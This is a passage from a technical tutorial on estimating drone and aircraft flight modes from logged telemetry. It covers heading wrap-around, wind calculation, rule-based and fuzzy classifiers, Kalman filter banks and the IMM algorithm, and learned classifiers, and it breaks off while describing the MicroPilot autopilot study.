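### Heading, turn rate and climb rate

Heading wraps at 360 degrees, so ordinary subtraction fails near north. If the heading goes from 359 to 2 degrees in 0.2 seconds, subtraction gives −357 degrees and a turn rate of −1,785 degrees a second. The correct difference is

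$$\Delta\psi = \bigl((\psi_2 - \psi_1 + 180) \bmod 360\bigr) - 180,$$

which gives 3 degrees, or 15 degrees a second. Averages have the same problem, since the ordinary mean of 359 and 1 is 180. The usual remedy is to average the sines and cosines and convert back to an angle.

Adding up the corrected differences gives an unwrapped heading, which keeps growing past 360 degrees as the drone circles. Fustagueras and Waltert unwrapped the track this way to count laps around an airfield. The method assumes that the heading changes by less than 180 degrees between reports. For the circling drone, a gap of more than 12.5 seconds breaks that assumption, and a left turn may look like a right turn.

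Turn rate is the change in heading divided by the time between readings, and climb rate is calculated the same way from altitude. Over a short interval, the noise can be larger than the real change. If heading readings have independent errors of 2 degrees, two readings 0.2 seconds apart give a turn rate with a typical error of 14 degrees a second, as large as the turn itself. Taking the readings 2 seconds apart reduces the error to 1.4 degrees a second.

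### Calculating the wind

The wind is the velocity over the ground minus the velocity through the air:

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{ground}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{air}}.$$

Suppose the drone holds a heading of 60 degrees, measured clockwise from north, at an airspeed of 20 m/s. Written as (east, north), its velocity through the air is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{air}} = (20\sin 60^\circ,\; 20\cos 60^\circ) = (17.3,\; 10.0)\ \text{m/s}.$$

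In ten seconds its position moves 203 m east and 130 m north, so its ground velocity is (20.3, 13.0) m/s. The difference is

$$\mathbf{w} = (3.0,\; 3.0)\ \text{m/s},$$

a wind of 4.2 m/s blowing towards the north-east. Meteorologists name winds by their origin and would call it a south-westerly.

The position errors again add about 0.4 m/s of uncertainty, here to each component, and a compass error of 2 degrees adds 0.7 m/s perpendicular to the drone's heading. The calculation assumes level flight and needs true airspeed, but many sensors report indicated airspeed, which is about 9 percent too low at an altitude of 2,000 m.

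A full circle flown by the drone is a good test of the whole preparation. Real wind keeps roughly the same direction while the drone turns. If the calculated wind rotates with the drone, the likely cause is a late heading signal or a faulty airspeed reading. Once the wind estimate is trustworthy, the engineer can look for the gusts that distinguish heading hold from track hold.

### How smoothing hides short modes

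Smoothing removes noise, but it also removes modes shorter than the smoothing window. Suppose the drone climbs at 3 m/s for three seconds between two level stretches. A ten-second moving average turns this into a bump that peaks at 0.9 m/s, so a rule with a climb threshold of 1 m/s misses it. A two-second average would keep the full 3 m/s for about a second.

*Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* reports the effect of smoothing on real flights. Without smoothing, a rule-based method found a median of 21 phase changes per flight, compared with 6 in the recorded labels. After smoothing with a bandwidth of 1 percent of the flight's duration, or 36 seconds in a one-hour flight, the median fell to 4. Smoothing removed most of the false changes, but probably some of the real ones too.

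### Rules as the first method

Hand-written rules are worth trying first because they need no training data and their mistakes are easy to trace. For the running example, one rule could report circling when the unwrapped heading has changed by more than 360 degrees in one direction within 40 seconds. However, this rule cannot detect circling until after a full lap.

Adolf and colleagues wrote such rules for drones at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Lola, a language in which each line computes a new stream of values from existing ones. One rule marks phases in which speed stays below a small bound for more than three seconds, which suggests that the drone is hovering. Engineers can then compare the detected phases with the commands in the log. Lola took seconds to process logs of flights up to 15 minutes long, and in tests on a flight computer it hardly affected the timing of the other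 software.

The published code differs slightly from this description. It tracks the highest and lowest speeds since its last reset and resets again when they differ by more than 1. After 150 samples without a reset (three seconds at 50 Hz), it reports a phase. Both a hovering drone and one cruising steadily at 10 m/s would pass this test. A hover rule should limit the speed itself and also check altitude to exclude a drone on the ground.

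### Fuzzy rules for flight phases

A fixed limit suits one type of vehicle, but ADS-B covers everything from light aircraft to jumbo jets. Sun, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2017), in *Flight Extraction and Phase Identification for Large Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast Datasets*, therefore used fuzzy logic, as Trang had for light aircraft. Each reading belongs to a category to a degree between 0 and 1:

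| Quantity | Category | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Ground | 1 at 0 ft, falling to 0 at 200 ft |
| | Low | Bell curve centred on 10,000 ft, width 10,000 ft |
| | High | Bell curve centred on 35,000 ft, width 20,000 ft |
| Vertical rate | Zero | Bell curve centred on 0, width 100 ft/min |
| | Positive | 0 up to 10 ft/min, rising to 1 at 1,000 ft/min |
| | Negative | The mirror image of "positive" |
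| Ground speed | Low | Bell curve centred on 0, width 50 knots |
| | Medium | Bell curve centred on 300 knots, width 100 knots |
| | High | Bell curve centred on 600 knots, width 100 knots |

The widths are standard deviations. Five rules combine the categories. Climb, for example, requires low altitude, medium speed and a positive vertical rate, while level flight requires the same altitude and speed with a vertical rate of zero. Each rule's score is that of its weakest condition, and the rule with the highest score applies.

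An aircraft at 10,000 ft and 300 knots that is climbing at 200 ft/min scores 0.14 for level flight and 0.07 for climb, so it is labeled level flight. At 240 ft/min the scores are 0.06 and 0.11, so the label is climb. The label changes abruptly at about 220 ft/min, even though the scores change gradually.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 500 flights by counting impossible transitions, such as cruise directly to ground. More than 95 percent of the flights had none. This is a weak test, because a program that labelled every point "cruise" would get a perfect score. The method did much worse on the regional jet's recorder data. Without smoothing, only 21 percent of those flights were free of implausible transitions, compared with 74 percent for a rule based only on whether the vertical rate was positive, negative or near zero.

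*Flight Phase Classification for Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Leško, Andoga and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of 18 fuzzy rules on three flights of a 7 kg fixed-wing drone. The rules used airspeed, altitude and motor current to distinguish take-off, flight and landing. They were right 81 percent of the time overall but only 27.5 percent during take-off. The take-offs lasted between 2 and 8 seconds, so even a short delay meant that most of the phase was mislabelled, and some delays reached 11 seconds. In one flight the drone touched down and took off again, and the rules labelled the low, slow circuit that followed as a landing. A small neural network with the same three inputs reached 94 percent accuracy.

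More elaborate rules can fail on irregular data. Fustagueras and Waltert wrote a rule for training circuits that looked for peaks and valleys in the aircraft's distance from the runway. On 315 flights, 95 percent of its detections were correct, but it found only 68 percent of the circuits, because noise and gaps created false peaks and pilots flew circuits of many shapes. A learned detector found 94 percent, although some of the test data may have been used to train it.

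### Flicker near a threshold

If a rule has a single threshold, its label flickers when the signal stays close to that threshold. Suppose a rule labels a drone as climbing when its measured climb rate is above 1 m/s. If the drone climbs at exactly 1 m/s and each reading has an independent error of 0.2 m/s, about half the readings fall on each side of the threshold. At five readings a second, the label changes about 150 times a minute.

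One fix is to use two thresholds. The rule might report a climb when the rate rises above 1.6 m/s and end it only when the rate falls below 0.4 m/s. Each threshold is then three standard deviations from the true rate, and false changes occur about every two and a half minutes. But the rule reacts later. If the climb rate increases by 0.5 m/s every second, it takes 1.2 seconds to go from 1 m/s to 1.6 m/s. The rule also keeps the previous label while the rate stays between the thresholds.

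The other fix is a minimum dwell time, as in the three-second hover rule. The label changes only after the signal has stayed on the other side of the threshold for, say, 15 consecutive readings. If errors in successive readings were independent, a drone still climbing at exactly 1 m/s would go 3.6 hours on average before a false change. Real errors are less independent, since a gust can push several seconds of readings the same way, so false changes will be more frequent. UN Regulation 157 similarly requires the threshold for a steering override to include both a force and a duration.

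A three-second dwell time delays every answer by three seconds. When analysing a stored log, the engineer can move the start of each mode back to the first of the 15 readings, but a live observer has to wait. The dwell time also eliminates modes shorter than three seconds. The second take-off in the touch-and-go flight of Leško and colleagues lasted two seconds, so this dwell time would have removed it even if the fuzzy rules had recognised it.

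## Estimating the mode when the motion in each mode is known

A rule with a fixed dwell time is slow to detect a turn even when the turn is immediately obvious. An engineer who knows the equations of motion for each mode can instead calculate the probability of each mode after every report. The clearer the signals are, the sooner the engineer can identify the mode.

### A bank of Kalman filters

The calculation uses a hybrid system that moves in small time steps. In mode $i$, the continuous state $x$ and the measurement $z$ follow

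$$x_k = A_i x_{k-1} + B_i u_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad z_k = C_i x_k + v_k,$$

where $u$ is the input, $w$ is a random disturbance such as a gust and $v$ is measurement noise. For the drone, the straight-flight equations keep the heading constant, and the turn equations change it by a fixed amount at every step.

The observer does not know when the mode will change, so the model treats the changes as random. A transition matrix $\Pi$ contains the probability $\pi_{ij}$ that a system in mode $i$ at one report will be in mode $j$ at the next. For straight flight and a turn it might be

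$$\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Hwang and colleagues chose this matrix for simulated aircraft after many trial runs. The next mode depends only on the current one, so the sequence of modes is a Markov chain.

One Kalman filter runs for each mode. Filter $j$ predicts the next measurement, and the report gives its residual $r_j$. The filter also calculates the variance $S_j$ that its residuals should have if its mode is the true one. For a single signal, the likelihood of mode $j$ is

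$$\Lambda_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S_j}}\exp\left(-\frac{r_j^2}{2S_j}\right).$$

A large residual lowers the likelihood, but less so if $S_j$ is large. The fraction in front compensates by shrinking as $S_j$ grows. If two filters both predict the report exactly, the one with twice the standard deviation gets half the likelihood. A vague model therefore gains no advantage from fitting almost any measurement.

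The probability $\mu_j$ of mode $j$ after the report is

$$\mu_j(k) = \frac{\Lambda_j \sum_i \pi_{ij}\,\mu_i(k-1)}{\sum_l \Lambda_l \sum_i \pi_{il}\,\mu_i(k-1)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of mode $j$ just before the report arrives, allowing for a possible switch. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by the likelihood, and the denominator makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1, even if the true mode is missing from the bank. Two modes with identical models always get equal likelihoods.

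### Two updates at the start of a turn

Suppose the observer gives straight flight a probability of 0.9 and a turn a probability of 0.1. The next heading report is 4 degrees from the straight-flight filter's prediction and 0.5 degrees from the turn filter's. Both filters' residuals have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the fraction in front of the exponential is the same for both and cancels.

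Before the report, the probability of a turn is

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14,$$

which leaves 0.86 for straight flight. The likelihoods, without the common factor, are

$$e^{-4^2/(2\cdot 2^2)} = 0.135 \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-0.5^2/(2\cdot 2^2)} = 0.969.$$

The report fits a turn about seven times better than straight flight. The probability of a turn becomes

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.969}{0.14 \times 0.969 + 0.86 \times 0.135} = 0.54.$$

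The probability of a turn is 0.53 before the next report and rises to 0.89 if that report gives the same residuals. A third such report would raise it to 0.98.

The first report could also have been a compass error. If the second report fits straight flight seven times better than a turn, the probability of a turn drops back to 0.14. An observer who announces a turn whenever the probability passes 0.5 would have raised a false alarm. A threshold of 0.8 would have prevented the false alarm, but would delay announcing a real turn by one report, or 0.2 seconds.

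Choosing the transition matrix involves the same trade-off between delay and false alarms. In the following table, the drone has flown straight long enough for the probabilities to settle, with each report fitting straight flight seven times better than a turn. The reports that follow fit a turn seven times better.

| Probability of staying in a mode | Average dwell time at five reports a second | Turn probability after 1 report | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
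|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 s | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 20 s | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 200 s | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a real turn takes two to four reports to detect. The same number of misleading reports in a row would cause a false alarm.

A matrix that allows no switching would be far worse. Starting from even odds, ten seconds of straight flight would raise the odds against a turn above $10^{42}$ to 1, and it would then take ten seconds of equally clear reports of a turn to bring them back to even.

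The right transition matrix depends on the reporting rate as well as the vehicle. A staying probability of 0.95 means an average dwell time of 20 reports, which is four seconds for the running example but 20 seconds for a system that reports once a second. A Markov chain also makes very short dwell times the most common. Hwang, Balakrishnan and Tomlin point out in *Performance Analysis of Hybrid Estimation Algorithms* that most physical systems stay in a mode longer than such a chain suggests, and conclude that the accuracy of the mode probabilities depends heavily on the likelihoods.

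### The interacting multiple model algorithm

The filters in a simple bank run independently, which causes a problem when the mode changes. While the drone flies straight, the turn filter keeps applying the wrong equations, so its estimate drifts from the drone's true state. When a turn begins, the turn filter starts from a bad estimate and may predict the first reports poorly.

The interacting multiple model algorithm, usually shortened to IMM, corrects this by letting the filters share their estimates. Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published it in 1988. *State Estimation* (2026) describes it as a merging of representative models that together cover the ways a system may move. After each report, the algorithm goes through five steps:

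1. Mixing. For each mode $j$, the algorithm calculates the probability that the system was in mode $i$ at the last report, given that it is in mode $j$ now:

$$\mu_{i|j} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\,\mu_i}{\sum_l \pi_{lj}\,\mu_l}.$$

It uses these probabilities as weights to blend the old estimates $\hat x_i$ into a new starting point for filter $j$, with a matching variance:

$$\hat x_{0j} = \sum_i \mu_{i|j}\,\hat x_i, \qquad P_{0j} = \sum_i \mu_{i|j}\left[P_i + (\hat x_i - \hat x_{0j})^2\right].$$

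2. Filtering. Each filter makes a prediction from its new starting point and corrects it with the report.
3. Likelihoods. The residual and its variance give $\Lambda_j$ for each filter.
4. Mode probabilities. The update formula gives the new $\mu_j$, and the mode with the highest probability is the mode estimate.
5. Combination. The algorithm averages the filters' estimates, weighted by the mode probabilities, to get one overall estimate of position, speed and heading. This average is only an output, and the next round starts from the separate estimates.

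In the example above, the turn filter's starting point before the first report gives the straight-flight estimate a weight of 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14, or 0.32, and its own estimate a weight of 0.68. If the straight-flight filter estimates a heading of 90 degrees and the turn filter estimates 92, the turn filter restarts from 91.4. The difference between the two estimates adds 0.9 square degrees to its variance. The straight-flight filter hardly changes, since its own estimate has a weight of 0.99.

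Mixing also keeps the number of filters small. The drone's current heading depends on when each earlier turn began and ended, so an exact calculation needs a separate filter for every possible history of modes. With two modes, there are two histories after one report, four after two reports and more than $10^{15}$ after ten seconds. In the IMM algorithm, each of the $N$ current estimates could continue into any of the $N$ modes, giving $N^2$ combinations. Mixing merges the combinations that lead into the same mode, so the next step needs only $N$ filters.

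The merged estimate no longer contains the exact times of earlier mode changes, so the algorithm is not optimal even when all the equations are linear (Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos, 2025, *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics*). But the loss seems to be small, since according to Hwang and colleagues the algorithm performs almost as well as more complex ones that keep $N^2$ histories.

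### Which mode changes are fastest to detect

Taking logarithms of the probability update shows when the true mode $T$ overtakes a wrong mode $i$. For a single signal, this happens when

$$\frac{r_T^2}{S_T} < \frac{r_i^2}{S_i} + \ln\frac{S_i}{S_T} + 2\ln\frac{\mu_T^-}{\mu_i^-},$$

where $\mu^-$ is the probability just before the report. For the first report of the turn, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 4 + 0 − 3.63, or 0.37. The turn overtook straight flight only narrowly, because its low starting probability cancelled most of the evidence.

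Hwang and colleagues used a condition of this kind to derive a bound on the detection delay. They found that the delay is short under three conditions, the first of which is that the residual variance of the old mode's filter is small compared with that of the new mode's filter. For example, a straight-flight filter with a small residual variance makes large errors relative to that variance as soon as a turn starts. A turn filter with a large residual variance stays consistent with straight flight for longer, so the end of a turn takes longer to detect. An engineer can calculate these variances from the model before any flight to rank the mode changes by how easy they are to detect.

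The second condition is that errors in each part of the state affect the measurements about equally. The third is that the estimate from the new mode's filter is still close to the true state when the mode changes. Mixing helps with the third, which explains why interacting filters detected the turns in the aircraft simulation sooner than independent ones.

Simpler simulations with a single state variable show when mixing helps. In one, Hwang and colleagues gave two modes the same dynamics but made the sensor four times as sensitive in the first. Independent filters took four steps to detect a change into the first mode and none to detect a change into the second. Interacting filters detected both immediately. In another simulation the dynamics differed strongly, and both methods had the same delays of zero and two steps. The predicted delays were upper bounds and sometimes well above the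 observed ones. In one case the predicted delay was 10 steps and independent filters took 5.

The error in the continuous state estimate grows while the mode estimate is wrong, and the filters need time in the correct mode to reduce it. Hwang and colleagues therefore require a minimum dwell time longer than the detection delay and this recovery time combined.

When two likelihoods are close, the algorithm easily picks the wrong mode. To separate them, Hwang and colleagues developed a variant called the residual-mean IMM. It relies on the fact that the true mode's residuals average zero, while a wrong mode's usually do not. The variant estimates the average residual $\bar r_j$ of each filter from the models and the current mode probabilities. It then divides each likelihood by the size of that average and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

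$$\Lambda_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{\Lambda_j/\lVert \bar r_j\rVert}{\sum_i \Lambda_i/\lVert \bar r_i\rVert}.$$

The variant was tested on a simulated 150-second flight at 480 knots with four straight stretches and three turns, at rates of 3, 1.5 and 4.5 degrees a second. A single turn model covered all three turns. Over 100 runs, the variant separated the modes' likelihoods more clearly than the standard algorithm and estimated the mode better. Tracking improved modestly, with the position error falling from 18 m to 15 m and the velocity error from 2.3 to 2.1 m/s. Because the averages depend on the current mode probabilities, a confident mistake about the mode may also distort the correction. The simulation also used models that suited the flight.

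### Estimating the mode after the flight

Someone analysing a stored log can also use the reports that came after the moment in question. This is called smoothing, but it is unrelated to the moving averages that blur short modes. In the two-update example, the live probability that the drone was turning at the first report was 0.54. Including the second report raises that probability to 0.86. If the second report had fitted straight flight instead, the probability would have fallen to 0.18, removing the false alarm from the record.

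Smoothing with unknown modes also has to deal with the growing number of histories. *iMHS* (Jiang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) stores the histories as a tree. With each new report, the program extends every branch by every possible mode, and branches with a common past share the calculations for it. The program stops extending any branch whose probability falls below 1 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on the threshold used. It can trace the remaining branches backwards to correct earlier estimates.

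Jiang and colleagues ran their smoother on the simulated aircraft task of Hwang and colleagues. It located the mode changes without delay, whereas the live interacting filters had been one or two steps late. On the longer flight with seven segments, they gave the program a separate model for each of the three turn rates and ran it both live and with smoothing. The live version stayed above 90 percent accuracy throughout the flight, and the smoothed version was more accurate.

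Pruning makes such a method harder to score. If the program discards the true history, it assigns that history a probability of zero, and a score based on whole histories becomes infinitely bad. Jiang and colleagues therefore scored the probability of the true mode at each moment separately, adding up the probabilities of all surviving histories that have that mode at that time.

They also used the smoother on real data, including a car that changed lanes four times on a California highway and a four-legged robot walking around a courtyard. For the robot, each mode specified which feet were on the ground. The reference modes came from another contact-detection program, so the scores measure agreement between the two programs.

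A live observer can get part of the benefit by waiting briefly. In the running example, estimating the mode as of the previous report delays the estimate by 0.2 seconds and would have given 0.86 instead of 0.54.

### Mode changes that depend on position or speed

A fixed transition matrix gives the drone the same chance of turning everywhere. But a drone on a route turns mostly at its waypoints, and the jetliner's "Capture" mode starts only near the selected altitude. If the observer knows these switching conditions, called guards, it can make the transition probabilities depend on the continuous state.

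Suppose a drone's chance of starting a turn is usually 1 percent per report but rises to 50 percent when it reaches a waypoint. After long straight flight, one report that fits a turn seven times better than straight flight would raise the probability of a turn to 0.88 at the waypoint, but only to 0.08 anywhere else. An observer who accounts for waypoints this way detects expected turns sooner and is less likely to mistake a gust for a turn between waypoints. However, a drone that flies straight past a waypoint may briefly appear to be turning.

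The observer does not know the drone's exact position, so it cannot be certain whether the guard is satisfied. Suppose the drone turns when it comes within 20 m of the waypoint. If the filter estimates that it is 24 m away, with a standard deviation of 3 m, there is a 9 percent chance that it is already within 20 m. The transition probability should be an average over the drone's possible positions.

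*Stochastic linear hybrid systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, develops an algorithm for such models and applies it to air traffic. Aircraft have to follow a flight plan or a clearance, so their mode changes depend on where they are. The changes are still partly random because navigation is imperfect and controllers don't know exactly what the pilot intends. The thesis reports that the algorithm is either more accurate or faster than earlier ones. It also uses the filter to check whether an aircraft is following its flight plan. If the aircraft is, the residuals should average zero with a known spread, and a statistical test can detect when they don't.

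Michael Hofbaur and Brian Williams proposed a more general model in *Mode Estimation of Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* (2002). In their probabilistic hybrid automata, each transition has a guard and a list of possible next modes with their probabilities. For example, when the pilot lowers the landing gear below a certain airspeed, the gear might move to "down" with probability 0.999 and to "stuck" with probability 0.001. A transition matrix alone cannot represent these conditions on the command and airspeed.

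Hofbaur and Williams model a whole system by connecting the automata of its components. The number of combined modes multiplies with each added component, and ten components with three modes each have 59,049 combinations. Running a filter for each would be impractical, so their method searches for the most probable combinations first and follows only those. It can stop when time runs out and return the best candidates found so far. Hofbaur and Williams wanted to detect failures that a program looking only for obvious changes would miss because the early symptoms are hidden in noise. However, the search may drop the true combination early because it looks improbable, and it cannot return to it later.

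### Inferring the destination

The same calculation can compare other hypotheses about a vehicle, as long as each one predicts the measurements. Petrizze, Koorehdavoudi and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Aerial Intruders from Trajectory Data*, use it to decide whether an object near an airport or a prison is a bird or a drone. They assume that both fly towards a series of waypoints and try to keep a constant speed on each leg, while wind disturbs them. The deviation $x$ from the intended speed follows

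$$m\,\dot x = -k\,x + w,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $k$ is the strength of the feedback and $w$ is the disturbance. A drone typically controls its speed more tightly than a bird, so it has a larger $k$. Its speed varies less and recovers sooner after a gust.

Petrizze and colleagues showed that, for a long enough recording, the best test needs only the variance of the speed data and the covariance between each reading and the next. In simulations where the drone's feedback was three times as strong as the bird's and the radar measured speed every half second, the test usually reached the right answer within seven readings. The probability of error fell roughly exponentially with the number of readings. If the two responses are nearly the same, the readings barely change the initial odds. Petrizze and colleagues call their equation a gross oversimplification, and they tested the method only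 on data generated from that equation. Since the test measures the strength of a feedback loop, it might also distinguish between two modes of one vehicle, one that controls speed tightly and one that controls it loosely.

The same comparison can be made between candidate destinations instead of between a bird and a drone. Each destination has a predicted track, and the residual is the difference between the measured track and the predicted one. Suppose a drone returning home could land at one of three sites, at bearings of 80, 84 and 120 degrees, and past flights suggest probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The measured track is 83 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The likelihoods, again without the common factor, are 0.32, 0.88 and practically zero. The second site now has a probability of 0.62, the first has 0.38, and the observer can rule out the third.

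Distance often limits the result more than noise does. Two side-by-side sites 200 m apart differ in bearing by 2.3 degrees from 5 km away and by 11.3 degrees from 1 km. An observer may have to wait until the drone is close to tell which site it is heading for. Treating each report as independent evidence can make the observer overconfident, because a drone that is slightly off its path tends to stay off it for several reports.

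The method needs a list of possible destinations and a realistic route to each one. If the drone has to fly around a restricted area, its first track may point at the wrong site, and a straight-line model would favour that site. The probability of keeping the same destination should be slightly below 1, because an operator can redirect the drone. The calculation applies only to modes that have a destination, so the observer should establish the mode first. A drone circling a fixed point, for example, heads in every direction once per lap.

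### Filters that learn some of their parts

Engineers often know the equations of motion better than the noise levels or the transition probabilities. Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos give the example of a car that mostly drives straight on some roads and mostly turns on others, so no fixed transition matrix suits both. Several recent methods therefore keep the structure of the IMM algorithm and replace the parts that are hard to specify.

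The smallest change is to let the transition probabilities vary. *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (2026) uses a separate reference filter to adjust them for satellites that either coast or manoeuvre. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and it starts from the same 0.9 and 0.1 as the example above.

An earlier method adjusted the noise levels instead. In *UAV Trajectory Tracking via RNN-enhanced IMM-KF with ADS-B Data*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of values in order, to set these levels during the flight. On one simulated test flight, an ordinary IMM filter with noise settings that had worked on other flights lost track of the drone in a sharp turn. The filter with learned settings kept track of it, and its total position error was 28.56 percent lower than that of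 an IMM filter tuned to that flight after the fact. The exact percentage means little with only one test flight, but the failure in the turn shows how sensitive the standard algorithm can be to its noise settings.

Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos replaced more of the algorithm with two recurrent networks. One estimates the mode probabilities from the measurements, and the other calculates how far each filter should move its estimate towards a measurement. Training requires the equations for each mode and recordings of the true position and velocity, but no mode labels, noise levels or transition matrix. In a simulation of a target that alternates between straight flight and a turn, this system tracked the target more accurately than the IMM algorithm.

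However, it was only slightly better than KalmanNet, an existing learned filter that used the straight-flight equations throughout, even during turns. A filter can evidently track position well without identifying the mode. The training also rewards only accurate positions and velocities, so the network could favour the turn equations in straight flight if that reduced the error. An engineer who wants to use its mode probabilities should first check them against known modes.

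In *IMMNet*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train on mode labels. They run four learned filters, one each for constant velocity, constant acceleration, left turns and right turns, and replace the transition matrix with a transformer, a neural network that compares all the recent measurements with one another. They trained and tested on 100,000 simulated aircraft trajectories, each 400 seconds long. The average position error was 0.29 m, compared with 1.32 m for the best of three IMM versions and 4.55 m for the worst.

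The comparison probably exaggerates IMMNet's advantage. The best IMM version assumed a measurement noise of 4 m, while the actual noise ranged from 1 to 7 m. All three IMM versions assumed a 0.8 probability of staying in the same mode at each update, which implies an average of five updates in each mode, but each aircraft changed mode only twice in 400 seconds. They also had one turn model, while IMMNet had two. The results are again position errors, which do not measure how often the estimated mode was right.

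Learned filters may also give inaccurate estimates of their own uncertainty. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports that a learned filter stayed close to the best possible accuracy when the measurement noise differed from that in training, but its calculated variances did not always match its actual errors. This is a serious problem for mode inference because the likelihood depends on the variance. If both filters in the two-update example had given a standard deviation of 1 degree instead of 2, the first report would have favoured a turn by about 2,600 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, and a single compass error would have been enough to make the observer almost certain of a turn.

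## Training a classifier on flights with labelled modes

The filters in the previous section need equations of motion for every mode. An engineer testing a supplier's sealed autopilot may not have these equations, but may have hundreds of recorded flights and a way to find out which mode was active at each moment. A classifier can learn from these labelled flights what the signals look like in each mode. It can only recognise modes that occur in the labelled flights, and it works best on new flights that resemble them.

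### What the labels cost

A ten-minute flight at five reports a second has 3,000 samples, but nobody has to label them one by one. An expert marks the times at which the mode changes and names the mode that begins at each. Every sample up to the next mark inherits that name. The labels for a whole flight are then a short list of pairs,

$$(t_1, s_1),\ (t_2, s_2),\ \dots$$

in which the system enters mode $s_k$ at time $t_k$. A mark that is two seconds late mislabels ten samples. This hardly matters for a mode that lasts a minute, but it mislabels two thirds of a mode that lasts three seconds.

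Even a few marks per flight are too many for a large archive, and *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* calls manual annotation of ADS-B data tedious. One solution is to do most of the labelling with rules. In *PilotBench* (2026), which contains 38 hours of recordings from two types of light aircraft, 45 percent of the flight-phase labels were missing. The developers filled them in with rules, refined the boundaries automatically and had experts check the result. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

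A simulator provides labels without manual annotation because its software already holds the simulated aircraft's state. *Trajectory Based Flight Phase Identification with Machine Learning for Digital Twins* uses the X-Plane flight simulator for this reason, and because data from an aircraft's internal sensors are rarely public. A trustworthy recorded mode flag also provides labels without manual annotation. An engineer can train a classifier on flights that have the flag, then apply it to flights that don't.

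### Classifying one window at a time

The simplest classifiers cut the log into short windows and label each one separately. With ten signals at five readings a second, a four-second window becomes a list of 200 numbers. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a mode. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each mode. It has trouble with circling because a drone can circle in either direction, and if a left bank raises the score, a right bank lowers it. A decision tree can put the two directions on separate branches.

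A four-second window is too short to tell a full circle from a corner in a route. A longer window contains more numbers and takes longer to train on, so it helps to summarise it first. In *Data mining and statistical modeling for flight test applications in e-VTOL aircraft*, Tarabay (2024) summarised windows of 10, 30 and 60 seconds by the average altitude and airspeed, the change in both, the total change in heading and the highest throttle setting. In the running example, the total change in heading over 30 seconds would be about 430 degrees for a circling drone and 90 degrees for one that rounds a right-angled corner.

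Tarabay gave each window the label that applied at its midpoint, so the 60-second window includes 30 seconds of data from after that moment. This works for a stored log, but a live observer would get every answer 30 seconds late. Windows that end at the latest report avoid this fixed delay, although a new mode still has to fill part of the window before the summary changes much.

### Labelling a whole sequence

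A neural network can take the entire log and label every sample at once. Each convolutional layer detects local patterns by sliding small filters along the log. A filter multiplies a few successive readings by weights and adds up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 on altitude turns the readings 100.0, 100.4 and 100.8 m into 0.8 m. At five readings a second, that is the height gained in 0.4 seconds, so the filter measures climb rate. Training sets the weights so that the network's labels match the expert's as closely as possible. Because each filter runs over the whole log, it detects a pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers combine the results into patterns that cover several seconds.

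Recurrent layers add memory. They carry a set of values $h_t$ from each time step to the next. In a common design, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, each value follows

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t,$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate computed from the new input and the old memory. The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the candidate replaces the old value. While $z_t$ stays near 0, the unit can retain a fact for minutes, such as that the drone has already taken off. The layer can also learn that a climb usually follows a take-off, much as the transition matrix does in a bank of filters.

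### F1 and the tolerance window

Precision is the share of reported mode changes that are real, and recall is the share of real changes that the classifier reports. F1 combines the two. With $TP$ correct reports, $FP$ false reports and $FN$ missed changes,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Suppose a flight has 7 mode changes and the classifier reports 9, 6 of which each match a different real change. Precision is 6/9, or 67 percent; recall is 6/7, or 86 percent; and F1 is 12/16, or 75 percent.

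A classifier rarely reports a mode change at exactly the right sample, so the engineer has to decide how large a timing error to accept. A tolerance window of one second accepts any report less than one second from a real change. A classifier that is always two seconds late would score 0 percent with this window and 100 percent with a window of five seconds. The right tolerance depends on the purpose. An investigator reconstructing the order of events in an accident may need one second, while five seconds is enough for counting how often a fleet uses a mode.

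The engineer can also use F1 for the modes themselves, calculating precision and recall over each mode's samples and averaging them across modes, so that a rare mode counts as much as a common one.

### The MicroPilot study

In the 2021 paper *Deep State Inference*, Foozhan Ataiefard, Mohammad Jafar Mashhadi, Hadi Hemmati and Neil Walkinshaw tested a network with both kinds of layer on a commercial drone autopilot made by the Canadian company MicroPilot. The result is early, but it covers the autopilot's internal states, which can be finer than the phases a pilot would name. A take-off, for instance, may pass through several states.

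MicroPilot had 948 system tests, each a simulated flight with wind gusts and sensor noise. The researchers ran them all and kept 888 logs, the longest lasting an hour. Each log contained ten signals sampled at 5 Hz. Five were sensor readings (pitch, roll, yaw, altitude and airspeed), and five were the autopilot's commands to the elevator, ailerons, rudder, throttle and flaps. A flight could pass through up to 25 states and changed state 7 times on average. The researchers used a random 90 percent of the flights for training, 5 percent for validation and the remaining 44 or so for testing.

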